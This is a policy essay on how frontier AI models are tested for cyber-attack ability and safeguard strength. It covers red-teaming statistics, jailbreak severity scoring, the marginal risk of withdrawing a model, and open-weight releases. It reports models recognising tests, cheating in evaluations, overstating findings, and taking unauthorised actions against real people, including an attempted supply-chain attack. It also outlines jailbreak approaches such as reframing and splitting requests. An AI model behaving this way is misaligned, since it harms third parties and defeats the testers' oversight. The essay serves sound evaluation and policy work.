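On average, Kimi K3 got about halfway through taking over the simulated network. On ExploitBench it never managed to run its own code on a target, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. UK AISI and CAISI therefore placed it well below the frontier. But it did take over the simulated network once, so they also concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if someone directs it and gives it access. For an attacker who can tolerate failed attempts, that single success may matter more than the average. UK AISI estimates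 that a full-length run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2.

### People with and without the model

All of these tests measure a model working alone. Governments also want to know how much a model adds to what a person can already do, which researchers call uplift. The direct way to measure uplift is a trial in which researchers recruit people of similar skill, randomly assign half to use the model, leave the rest with ordinary tools, and compare how many in each group complete the task.

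Such trials need many participants. Suppose 20 of 50 participants succeed with the model and 10 of another 50 succeed without it. The difference is 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 38 points, so the benefit could be trivial or very large. A newer model may also be on sale before the trial is finished.

None of the UK AISI and CAISI results above comes from a trial of this kind. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes uplift from autonomy, where the AI carries out the attack itself, but estimates uplift from capture-the-flag scores. These scores are a weak substitute for such a trial, because a person may supply what the model lacks. Mowshowitz reports in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* that the security company XBOW found Mythos Preview extremely good at auditing source code, less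 good at confirming that an attack would work, and prone to overstating the practical importance of its discoveries. An expert can discard false leads that a novice may not recognise, so the same model could help the expert much more.

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons.

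### Attempts to break the safeguards

Testers measure safeguards mainly by red-teaming, which means attacking the model themselves or paying others to. For example, Anthropic ran a bug bounty before launching Fable 5. The headline result was more than 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak. That figure is hard to compare with other results because an hour of a skilled attacker's time is so different from an hour of a beginner's.

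For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, but those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. A cost estimate is more useful to a regulator than a verdict of "secure" or "insecure" because the regulator can compare it with what different attackers are able to pay.

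CAISI tests each model with the same 30 malicious cyber requests, first without a jailbreak and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks works best on that model. It also scores how much relevant detail the answers contain, because a jailbroken model may comply without producing anything useful. With GLM-5.2, jailbreaks often made the answers less detailed.

The wording of a request strongly affects whether a model refuses it. Every item on CAISI's list has an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. When CAISI gave the same model ten exploit-writing tasks without that framing, it never refused. A competent attacker would also leave that framing out. Testers also have to check that a model still answers harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces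 an index that counts both refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones.

### Why a capability score can be wrong

**Weak set-ups understate ability.** To keep results comparable over the years, UK AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its time-horizon tests and gives them only simple supporting software, which it acknowledges lowers their scores. On the cyber ranges, performance was still rising at 100 million tokens. Results also depend on the version tested. Two versions of Mythos Preview had the same name, but the second reached results the first had not. If a government tests an early version and the developer keeps training it, the model released to the public will differ from the one the government approved.

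A low score is weak evidence of safety. Liu and colleagues tested models available up to the end of January 2026 and found they consistently failed tasks requiring long-range planning. In April, UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack.

**Easy tests stop distinguishing between models.** UK AISI's time-horizon suite has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time under the token limit. GPT-5.5 completed five every time under the limit, and the sixth every time once the testers removed the limit. The institute can say that both models are very good at these tasks but has little basis for saying how good. METR had the same problem with its software tasks. It estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon at 50% reliability to be 16 hours or more, near the top of what it could measure.

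Mowshowitz reports that the critic Gary Marcus objected that this limit appears only because testers accept so many failures. Marcus argued that models would fall far short of it at 95% reliability. His objection is reasonable for a company deciding whether to trust a model with its accounts. But an attacker who can easily retry needs much less reliability, so the 50% figure is probably more relevant to decisions about misuse.

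**Models can recognise tests or cheat in them.** Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment to see what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite the precautions, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it. A model with that knowledge could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, though what OpenClaw found out is not evidence that it would.

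Cheating inflates a model's score, because a model that finds the flag through an oversight in the test gets the same mark as one that broke in. In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers can catch some of it by reading the record of what the model did, but a long attack produces such an enormous record that the institute has had to build software to help staff review it.

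**A cyber range is easier to attack than a defended network.** In "The Last Ones", no defenders respond, setting off alarms carries no penalty, and the designers made sure a route to the end exists. For these reasons, AISI says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. A high score on the range may overstate the danger to a large bank, but much less so the danger to a small firm whose security nobody monitors.

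Real networks also contain flaws that nobody planted. In a two-week exercise, the AI Security Institute had frontier models look for flaws in a staging copy of its own research platform. The models helped it find several, including a previously unnoticed one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. Because the institute was examining its own system, the exercise does not show that an outsider could have got in.

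UK AISI is adding active defences to its ranges, but greater realism has also caused problems. The institute disclosed that agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during an exercise that compared an old range with a new one across 122 runs with seven models. In one case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). The test itself created risk, as with the break-in at Hugging Face.

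### What a thousand failed attacks can prove

Safeguard tests have a further problem, which better tasks would not remove. Suppose that testers attack a model n times and fail every time. Let p be the chance that any one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

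(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If 1,000 attempts to break a safeguard all fail, the success rate could still be as high as about 3/1,000, or 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts at that rate has a chance of 1 − 0.997^1000, or about 95%, of succeeding at least once. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 1,000 failures don't establish that.

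| Failed attempts in testing | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance that 1,000 attacks at that rate succeed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3% |

To show that attacker has at most a 1% chance of success, testers would need to see about 300,000 attempts fail in a row. Automated testing can make that many attempts, but then it becomes hard to defend the assumption that they are independent.

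Independence means that each attempt has the same chance of success and that the result of one does not affect the next. Red-teamers usually try many variations on a few ideas. If 1,000 attempts consist of 20 variations on each of 50 ideas, and the variations on an idea all succeed or fail together, the testers have effectively made 50 attempts. The upper bound is then about 6% per idea.

Attacks on a model's safeguards aren't independent of each other, because attackers learn from failures and can copy a technique that worked for someone else. They may also use a technique that no tester tried. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Testers could not have used failed attempts with older methods to set an upper limit on its success rate.

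Where safeguards are weaker, testers see some attacks succeed and can estimate the success rate directly. The security company Gray Swan tests models with jailbreaks seeking help with chemical and biological weapons. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attempt succeeds on the chemical requests at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker free to keep trying would have an even chance of success after about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second.

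Monitoring can stop people from trying again. Suppose that the success rate is 0.3% and that each failed attempt carries a 5% chance that the developer notices and closes the account. The attacker's chance of succeeding before that happens is

0.003 ÷ (0.003 + 0.997 × 0.05) ≈ 5.7%

compared with 95% for someone who can make 1,000 attempts undisturbed. If the developer notices only 1% of failures, the figure is 23%. An attacker who can open 50 accounts one after another gets back to about 95%, so monitoring depends heavily on how easily a banned user can return. It can also help after a successful attack, if the developer finds the technique in its records and blocks it before others use it.

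A government should ask for the detection rate as well as the red-teaming result, because a model with a weaker classifier and good monitoring may be harder to misuse than one with a stronger classifier and no monitoring. Developers cannot monitor open-weight models at all, and users can easily remove the refusals, so CAISI treats its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on what a determined user could get from the model.

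### Grading a jailbreak

If testing cannot rule out jailbreaks, officials need a way to tell serious ones from trivial ones. They had none in June. On the day the government lifted its controls, Anthropic proposed four criteria, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, including weaker AI models.
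- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and prompting skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

Anthropic then published a fuller draft, which adds up the scores and converts the total into one of five Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated informational. Reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the model had revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to block the technique.

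The severity of a jailbreak can fall without any change to the model or its safeguards. The draft's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because any scanner detects the flaw.

As a hypothetical example of the scoring, suppose a researcher finds that a series of code-review questions leads a model to write working attacks on home routers. Assume that each criterion is scored from 0 to 4, and that a total of 1 to 4 is low, 5 to 8 medium, 9 to 12 high and 13 to 16 critical.

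| Criterion | What the researcher found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Half of the attacks work; weaker public models manage one in twenty | 3 |
| Breadth | Works on routers from six makers, but on no other devices | 2 |
| Ease of weaponisation | Takes an experienced user about an hour of prompting | 2 |
| Discoverability | Not public, but a specialist could find it within a few weeks | 1 |

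The total is 8, so the case is rated medium. If someone posts the technique online, discoverability rises to 4 and the total to 11, which raises the rating to high. If another developer releases a model that writes the same attacks for anyone who asks, the capability gain falls to zero and the rating drops to informational, even though the routers are in as much danger as before.

Because the scores are added, a jailbreak that gives experts a devastating new ability but is narrow, laborious and secret can get the same total as one that is mildly bad in every respect. The first is much more worrying if a foreign intelligence service has it. The rule that lets reviewers raise a level is meant for such cases, but it brings back the discretion that a scoring system is supposed to limit.

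The idea has since spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Ferreira (2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Like Anthropic's draft, the proposal borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software.

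### Who should do the scoring

A developer has an interest in a low score, because it could lose a product over a high one. Anthropic had just lost two products for more than two weeks when it made its proposal. It said of Amazon's finding that other models could do the same. On that account, the capability gain would have been zero and the case merely informational. Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is still sensible, and a government that wants to estimate marginal risk has to do it in some form. But so much depends on this one score that the developer should not be the only one to set it. The rule against lowering a level offers little protection, since a developer can choose low scores to begin with.

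Others who could score a jailbreak's severity also have a stake in the result. The researcher who finds a jailbreak benefits if it is rated serious, and a competitor may too. A government that has already withdrawn a model will want to justify the decision. Two weeks after the June order, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, still described the exact severity of the Fable 5 jailbreak as contested. Both sides had published their conclusions, but neither had published evidence that an outsider could use to score the jailbreak.

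The work could be divided by who has the necessary information. Government testers such as CAISI and UK AISI are well placed to judge capability gain and breadth because they have run several companies' models on the same tasks. CAISI has done so with system-level safeguards switched off. The developer has the usage records, so it can check them for signs that anyone has already exploited the technique. The developer could issue a provisional score within hours, which the government testers could then confirm or change. Publishing the reasons for each score, but not the technique itself, would let outside experts see where the developer and the testers disagree.

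Any such arrangement also relies on people reporting what they find. Anthropic now accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 from anyone, without payment or a confidentiality agreement, and lets researchers publish once they have agreed the timing with the company. Most other developers leave jailbreaks out of their disclosure programmes, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. A researcher who jailbreaks one of their models has no agreed place to report it, and a government may again learn of it during a phone call about something else.

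## What a restriction achieves when other models can do the same

Withdrawing a model prevents only the attacks that attackers cannot carry out by other means. Governments therefore need to estimate the model's marginal risk, the extra harm its availability causes.

Suppose that attackers succeed in 10% of their attempts with a certain model and in 9% with the next best tool. Removing the model lowers their success rate by one percentage point, which prevents a tenth of the harm. The other nine-tenths happens anyway. Call the share prevented r:

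r = (success rate with the model − success rate with the next best tool) ÷ success rate with the model

In this example, r = (10 − 9) ÷ 10 = 10%. The formula assumes that, with or without the model, attackers make the same number of attempts and do the same damage each time they succeed. If the model also makes attacks so cheap that more people try them, removing it prevents a larger share of the damage than r.

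Even when r is low, restricting a model may be justified if the total harm is large enough. If r is 0.1, a restriction prevents $1 million of $10 million in damage, which would hardly justify taking a product away from hundreds of millions of users. Preventing $10 billion of $100 billion in damage might justify it.

### What raises and lowers the share

The value of r depends heavily on the kind of attack. Suppose one model completes each step of an intrusion 90% of the time and its nearest rival 85%. For a one-step attack, the two are almost interchangeable. If an attack requires 32 successful steps, the better model succeeds 3.4% of the time and the rival 0.55%, so removing the better model prevents most of the successful attacks.

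Retries lower r. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, the best US model took over a simulated company network in seven of ten attempts, and the open-weight Kimi K3 did so in one of ten. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten and attempts are independent, an attacker who uses it twenty times has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Situation | Success with the model | Success with the next best tool | r |
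|---|---|---|---|
| The opening example | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| One step of an attack | 90% | 85% | 6% |
| 32 such steps in a row | 3.4% | 0.55% | 84% |
| One attempt on the simulated network | 70% | 10% | 86% |
| Twenty attempts on the simulated network | almost 100% | 88% | 12% |

An attacker can realistically make twenty attempts only if the target doesn't notice the earlier ones, so r is higher for a bank with a good security team than for a small firm with none. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that the AI-run campaigns seen so far exploited unpatched systems, default credentials and exposed services. In one campaign, which Anthropic detected in September 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercial coding agent to do an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work against about thirty organisations. The group's tools were mostly open source. Attackers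 who choose poorly secured targets don't need the newest model, so withdrawing it would barely affect them.

Price also matters. AISI found that, on tasks both models solved every time, the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Some attackers also care about privacy. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals gain more from an open-weight model running on their own machines, where no provider can watch them, than from a guarded frontier model. If he is right, many criminals would choose the weaker model anyway, and r for the frontier model is close to zero in their case.

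### The June finding and the model behind it

Anthropic's tests imply that r was zero for the finding that led to the June order. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers. All eight models that Anthropic tested, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration in Amazon's report of how to exploit a flaw.

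Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a large stake in the result. The task was also fairly easy. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had received the research from Anthropic, said that Amazon's researchers had asked three Claude models to review batches of open-source code with known vulnerabilities, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Fable 5 refused at first, and the researchers needed a manual process of several steps to get scripts that tested whether a patch worked. Many models can spot a known flaw in a small batch of code. The comparison did not test the abilities that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos, which were finding unknown flaws in large programs and combining them into attacks.

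The government was worried about the abilities behind the safeguards. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if researchers in the US could jailbreak Fable 5, so could foreign adversaries. If they were right and no other available model had those abilities, a complete bypass would have given attackers something new. In that case, r for the whole model would have been high, even though r for Amazon's finding was zero.

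Dozens of cybersecurity practitioners, including Moussouris, disputed both parts of this reasoning in an open letter on 15 June. They doubted that the reported results counted as offensive, and wrote that GPT-5.5, other Claude models and Kimi could reproduce them. They described Mythos-class models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They noted that OpenAI's Daybreak had similar abilities and that the order did not cover it.

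The letter's account of the finding matches Anthropic's tests. It is less clear whether Mythos was unique. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. But Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on UK AISI's hardest set of tasks, while Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its specialist model GPT-5.5-Cyber more capable and more permissive during the shutdown, and that the model beat Mythos 5 on important benchmarks.

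A rival model lowers r only if attackers can get it. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. GPT-5.5-Cyber therefore gave registered banks a good substitute for a restricted model, but it was of little use to thieves, who would have had to register first.

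ExploitBench scores give a rough idea of how much attackers' alternatives matter. Mythos Preview scored 57% and GPT-5.5 41% in CAISI's tests. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 24% in joint tests by UK AISI and CAISI, slightly more than in CAISI's earlier assessment. If those scores were attackers' success rates, removing Mythos Preview would prevent 28% of the harm where attackers could switch to a version of GPT-5.5 without safeguards, and 58% where they had only GLM-5.2. The calculation is crude because ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress.

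The government therefore had some reason to worry about what the model could do without its safeguards. But to justify withdrawing it over this jailbreak, officials also needed evidence that Amazon's technique, or an extension of it, could unlock those abilities. They published no such evidence, and Anthropic said the technique exposed no capability specific to Mythos.

### How far open-weight models trail

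Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the order. AISI found that it performed about as well on single-skill cyber tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks it matched a closed model released just under seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. CAISI (2026) ran its own evaluations and judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

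AISI cautioned that these results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came close to repeating it. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic's researchers then tested GLM-5.3, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that it can build complete exploits on its own, the ability that had set Mythos Preview apart less than five months before. In July, Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model in UK AISI and CAISI's tests, had failed to run its own code on any of ExploitBench's 41 targets.

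Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in warning about it, but independent testers also found GLM-5.3 strong. The security firm Irregular gave it 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of cyber capability to place GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

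A lag in months gives a rough value of r over time if we assume that restricting a closed model prevents all the harm from its misuse until an equally capable open-weight model appears, and none afterwards. If the harm would have been spread evenly over two years, the restriction prevents 17% of it with a four-month lag and 29% with a seven-month lag. It prevents more if defenders use the lag to patch vulnerabilities.

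The US government has little influence over when other developers release comparable models. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from CNAS, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable open-weight models, so persuading one of them to wait would still leave at least six others.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot applied something like a marginal-risk test to its own product. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its new open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

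| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

DeepSeek V4.1-Flash is also an open model, so attackers already had a tool that solved 85.7% of the tasks. Measured against that model, r for the uncut version would have been only about 5%. The cuts put K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's model, so on this test the release added nothing to what anyone could already download.

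Despite the cuts, K3.1 Pro kept more than four-fifths of its gain over K3, which suggests that most of its hacking ability came from general training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that Moonshot had given the model much more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) across hundreds of kinds of task. He also warns that the announcement is a launch post rather than a technical report. All four figures are Moonshot's and come from a single test.

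Removing dangerous material from a model's training data probably lasts better than training the model to refuse. Refusal training leaves the skill in the model, so someone can recover it by stripping out the refusals. If the model never learned the skill, they have to teach it, though anyone with the weights, the right data and enough computing power can try.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains a second model to give similar answers. The developer doesn't need the strong model's weights, only an account or, more often, thousands of accounts.

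A wide release can therefore shorten the time until substitutes appear. The simple formula for r leaves out this argument for restriction because it treats the next best tool as fixed. If withdrawing a model stops competitors from training their own models on its outputs, it also keeps r high for longer.

Sources disagree about how much competitors gain from distillation. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) quotes a White House memorandum of 23 April, which states that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". He replies that this was true a few months earlier but is no longer always true, and cites the cyber skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample.

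The White House view fits Kimi K3 better. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at writing exploits than the leading American models. This is plausible, at least for a model copied from Fable 5, because Fable 5's classifiers pass cybersecurity requests to an older model. Anyone collecting Fable 5's answers would therefore get plenty of good code but very little advanced hacking. If this hypothesis is correct, safeguards on a widely available model also slow the spread of the skills they restrict.

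Developers can teach a model hacking without copying a stronger one. Axios reported that Z.ai let GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Developers who do train on a stronger model's outputs can switch to another if one company's model is withdrawn. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris wrote, without giving figures, that the June order inconvenienced Chinese developers but did not slow them down, because they carried on with GPT-5.5 and other capable models.

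### Why open-weight releases need another test

For a closed model, officials can compare the help an attacker could get despite the safeguards with what the same attacker could get elsewhere. They have to make this comparison for an open-weight model with the safeguards removed, because users can remove them. UK AISI's testers did not need to remove the safeguards from DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a task but complied when they asked again. In joint tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

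GLM-5.3 had more protection than most open-weight models. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai also gave selected security partners access before publishing the weights. Fasano and colleagues still got past the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on the safeguarded Claude models they tested.

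Open-weight releases are also permanent, so mistakes do more damage. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is far more dangerous than its tests suggested. If it is, it causes 100 units of extra damage a month until another developer releases an equally capable open-weight model six months later. If the developer can withdraw the model after one month, the expected damage is 0.1 × 100 × 1 = 10 units. If nobody can withdraw it, the expected damage is 0.1 × 100 × 6 = 60 units. A government could reasonably approve the closed release and oppose the open one, even though both models have the same capabilities and the same r on the first day.

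The first open-weight model to reach a dangerous level of capability makes that capability permanently available to everyone, while the second adds little. Officials who want to use r here should therefore compare a model with the best one that people can already download, not with closed models, which their developers can still monitor and withdraw.

AISI points out that organisations benefit from being able to run open-weight models privately, adapt them to their own tasks and rely on a version that no provider can change or discontinue. After June, foreign governments and businesses had a new reason to value that permanence.

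### Allied defenders and foreign customers

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, examine how the June order affected countries without a frontier developer. Businesses and government users in allied states lost access without warning and usually had no contractual remedy, because the supplier was obeying the law. Some companies had built the models into their daily operations, and their work stopped mid-task.

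They also worry about cyber defence. If attackers can use frontier models and a country's defenders cannot, the country's security falls behind. The restriction may then do more harm than good. In the opening example, removing a model lowered attackers' success rate from 10% to 9%. If losing the model also caused defenders to leave more flaws unpatched, the rate might instead rise to 11%, and r would be −10%.

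That example is hypothetical, and nobody has shown that the June shutdown led to a successful attack on an ally. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the danger as a future one, because basic security failings still account for most intrusions. The shutdown lasted less than three weeks, so it probably did little harm to foreign defenders. A year-long restriction could harm them much more if their attackers had GLM-5.3.

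The order may have a longer-lasting effect on demand. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and then kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. The three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars.

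Few countries could do the same with frontier AI. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the cost of the most advanced models multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year, and the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind such systems. They recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access, run models on infrastructure they control, share resources with their neighbours and keep open-weight models as a hedge. But the most capable open-weight models are Chinese, and the Chinese government could restrict future ones.

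Z.ai has tried to benefit from the doubts about American suppliers. Baptista and Chen report that it presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Mythos's restricted access, and argued that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too. The evidence that demand is shifting is still mostly warnings and plans, with little data on what foreign customers bought. If those customers do move to Chinese models, their money and feedback will help improve the models, and r will be lower the next time Washington withdraws one of its own suppliers' models.

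### "Someone else will release it"

Every developer can say that holding back its model is pointless because a competitor will soon offer the same capabilities. If governments accepted this argument every time, they could never restrict any model.

Attackers can't use a model that nobody has released, so r should be calculated from the tools they have now. People who make this argument often treat predicted models as if they were already available. A forecast of the lag can instead be used to estimate how long the benefit will last. Competitors' releases are not automatic either, because developers can choose to delay or limit them. Z.ai delayed its weights, Moonshot cut its model's skills and Anthropic paused its own releases in November, though two weeks is a short delay.

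The argument also fails when several developers cite one another's models. Suppose that attackers succeed 10% of the time with either of two companies' models, and 2% of the time with the next best tool. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its model alone would achieve nothing, because attackers would switch to the other. But withdrawing both would lower the success rate by eight percentage points, so r for the pair is 80% and the two models together account for most of the harm.

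A government should therefore calculate r for all the comparable models it can restrict, and treat the strongest model it can't restrict as the next best tool. The United States can restrict American closed models, but not open-weight models already in circulation. The June order named one company and left GPT-5.5 on sale. If GPT-5.5 was comparable, as the open letter maintained, the order was too narrow to achieve much even if the danger was real.

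Small increases can also add up to a large one. If each new model raises attackers' success rate by 5% relative to the one before, r is never more than about 5%, and a regulator who looks only at the latest release will approve every model. After fifteen releases, the success rate has more than doubled. The regulator could see the total increase by also comparing each model with a fixed starting point, such as the best tool freely available a year earlier.

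In some cases the objection is correct. Once an equally capable open-weight model is in circulation and costs no more to use, attackers can switch to it when a closed model is withdrawn. The closed model's developer could monitor users and ban them, but nobody can monitor how attackers use the open-weight model.

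## Deciding on release when one skill serves defence and attack

When a government withdraws a model, attackers and defenders both lose a tool. In cybersecurity, both groups want the model for much the same work, so officials have to judge how much and how soon a release would help each side, and what attackers could get elsewhere.

### From discovery to an installed fix

A flaw in a program remains dangerous until someone finds it, confirms it is real, fixes it and installs the fix on the machines that run the program. Models speed up some of these steps much more than others.

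Attackers and defenders both benefit from finding bugs faster. In the interview *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026), Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, says that in 2025 models became better at finding bugs than all but a handful of human experts, at far lower cost. A company can use models to search its own code before shipping a product, though a thorough search is expensive. Stamos says Palo Alto Networks spent about a million dollars running Mythos on its code. An attacker can search any open-source program in the same way and needs only one usable flaw, while the defender has to deal with all of them.

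Confirming a flaw takes more work for the defender than for the attacker. Models report false alarms along with real flaws, and somebody has to reproduce each one and decide how serious it is. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that by early November 2026 Stenberg had analysed 34 and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. An attacker can just try the exploit, and a false lead wastes little more than computing time. A model that writes working exploits also helps the defender, because a demonstration proves that the flaw is real.

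Only the defender has to repair the flaw. A model can write the patch and a test for it. But publishing a patch helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. Greig (2026), in *Google*, quotes Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at the company, as saying that attackers may find it easier to use AI for this than to look for unknown flaws.

Installing a fix is often the slowest step. On 8 November 2026 the security company VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in OpenEMR, free medical-records software that an estimated 100,000 healthcare providers use. It also set up decoy servers running vulnerable versions. Within a day attackers were exploiting five of the flaws, and the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks over the next 23 days (Baines, 2026, *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*). The decoys showed how fast attackers moved, but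 not how many clinics they reached. By contrast, the credit-rating agency Moody's found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch (Poireault, *Infosecurity Magazine*).

A model can speed up nearly everything an attacker has to do, but the defender must still wait for people to check reports, approve changes and update machines.

### Why a request does not reveal its purpose

Defenders and attackers make requests that look the same, so a developer cannot simply tell its model to help one and refuse the other. A request to scan a private code base for common security weaknesses may come from its owner or from someone who has stolen it.

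Asking users to explain themselves doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can lie. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) describe a request to search a company's cloud storage for passwords, download the files and delete the access logs. Three frontier models refused the request when it came with one introduction and complied when it came with another, although the requested actions were identical. CAISI found the same weakness when it tested GLM-5.2.

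Attackers can also divide a job into parts that look harmless. Linder and colleagues cite the Chinese state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which the attackers split their operation into many small tasks.

Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the security firm Irregular, propose ignoring the stated purpose and judging what the answer would enable someone to do. They rate each request on five properties:

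- **Contribution to an attack:** how much of the attacker's work the answer would do.
- **Offensive risk:** how much harm the attack could cause.
- **Technical complexity:** how much expertise the answer would supply.
- **Defensive benefit:** how much the answer could improve someone's security.
- **Legitimate frequency:** how often honest users ask for something similar.

Checking code for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack. Scanning the code for security flaws contributes a little, and writing an exploit for each flaw contributes much more. Finding vulnerable targets online and running the exploits against them is nearly a complete attack.

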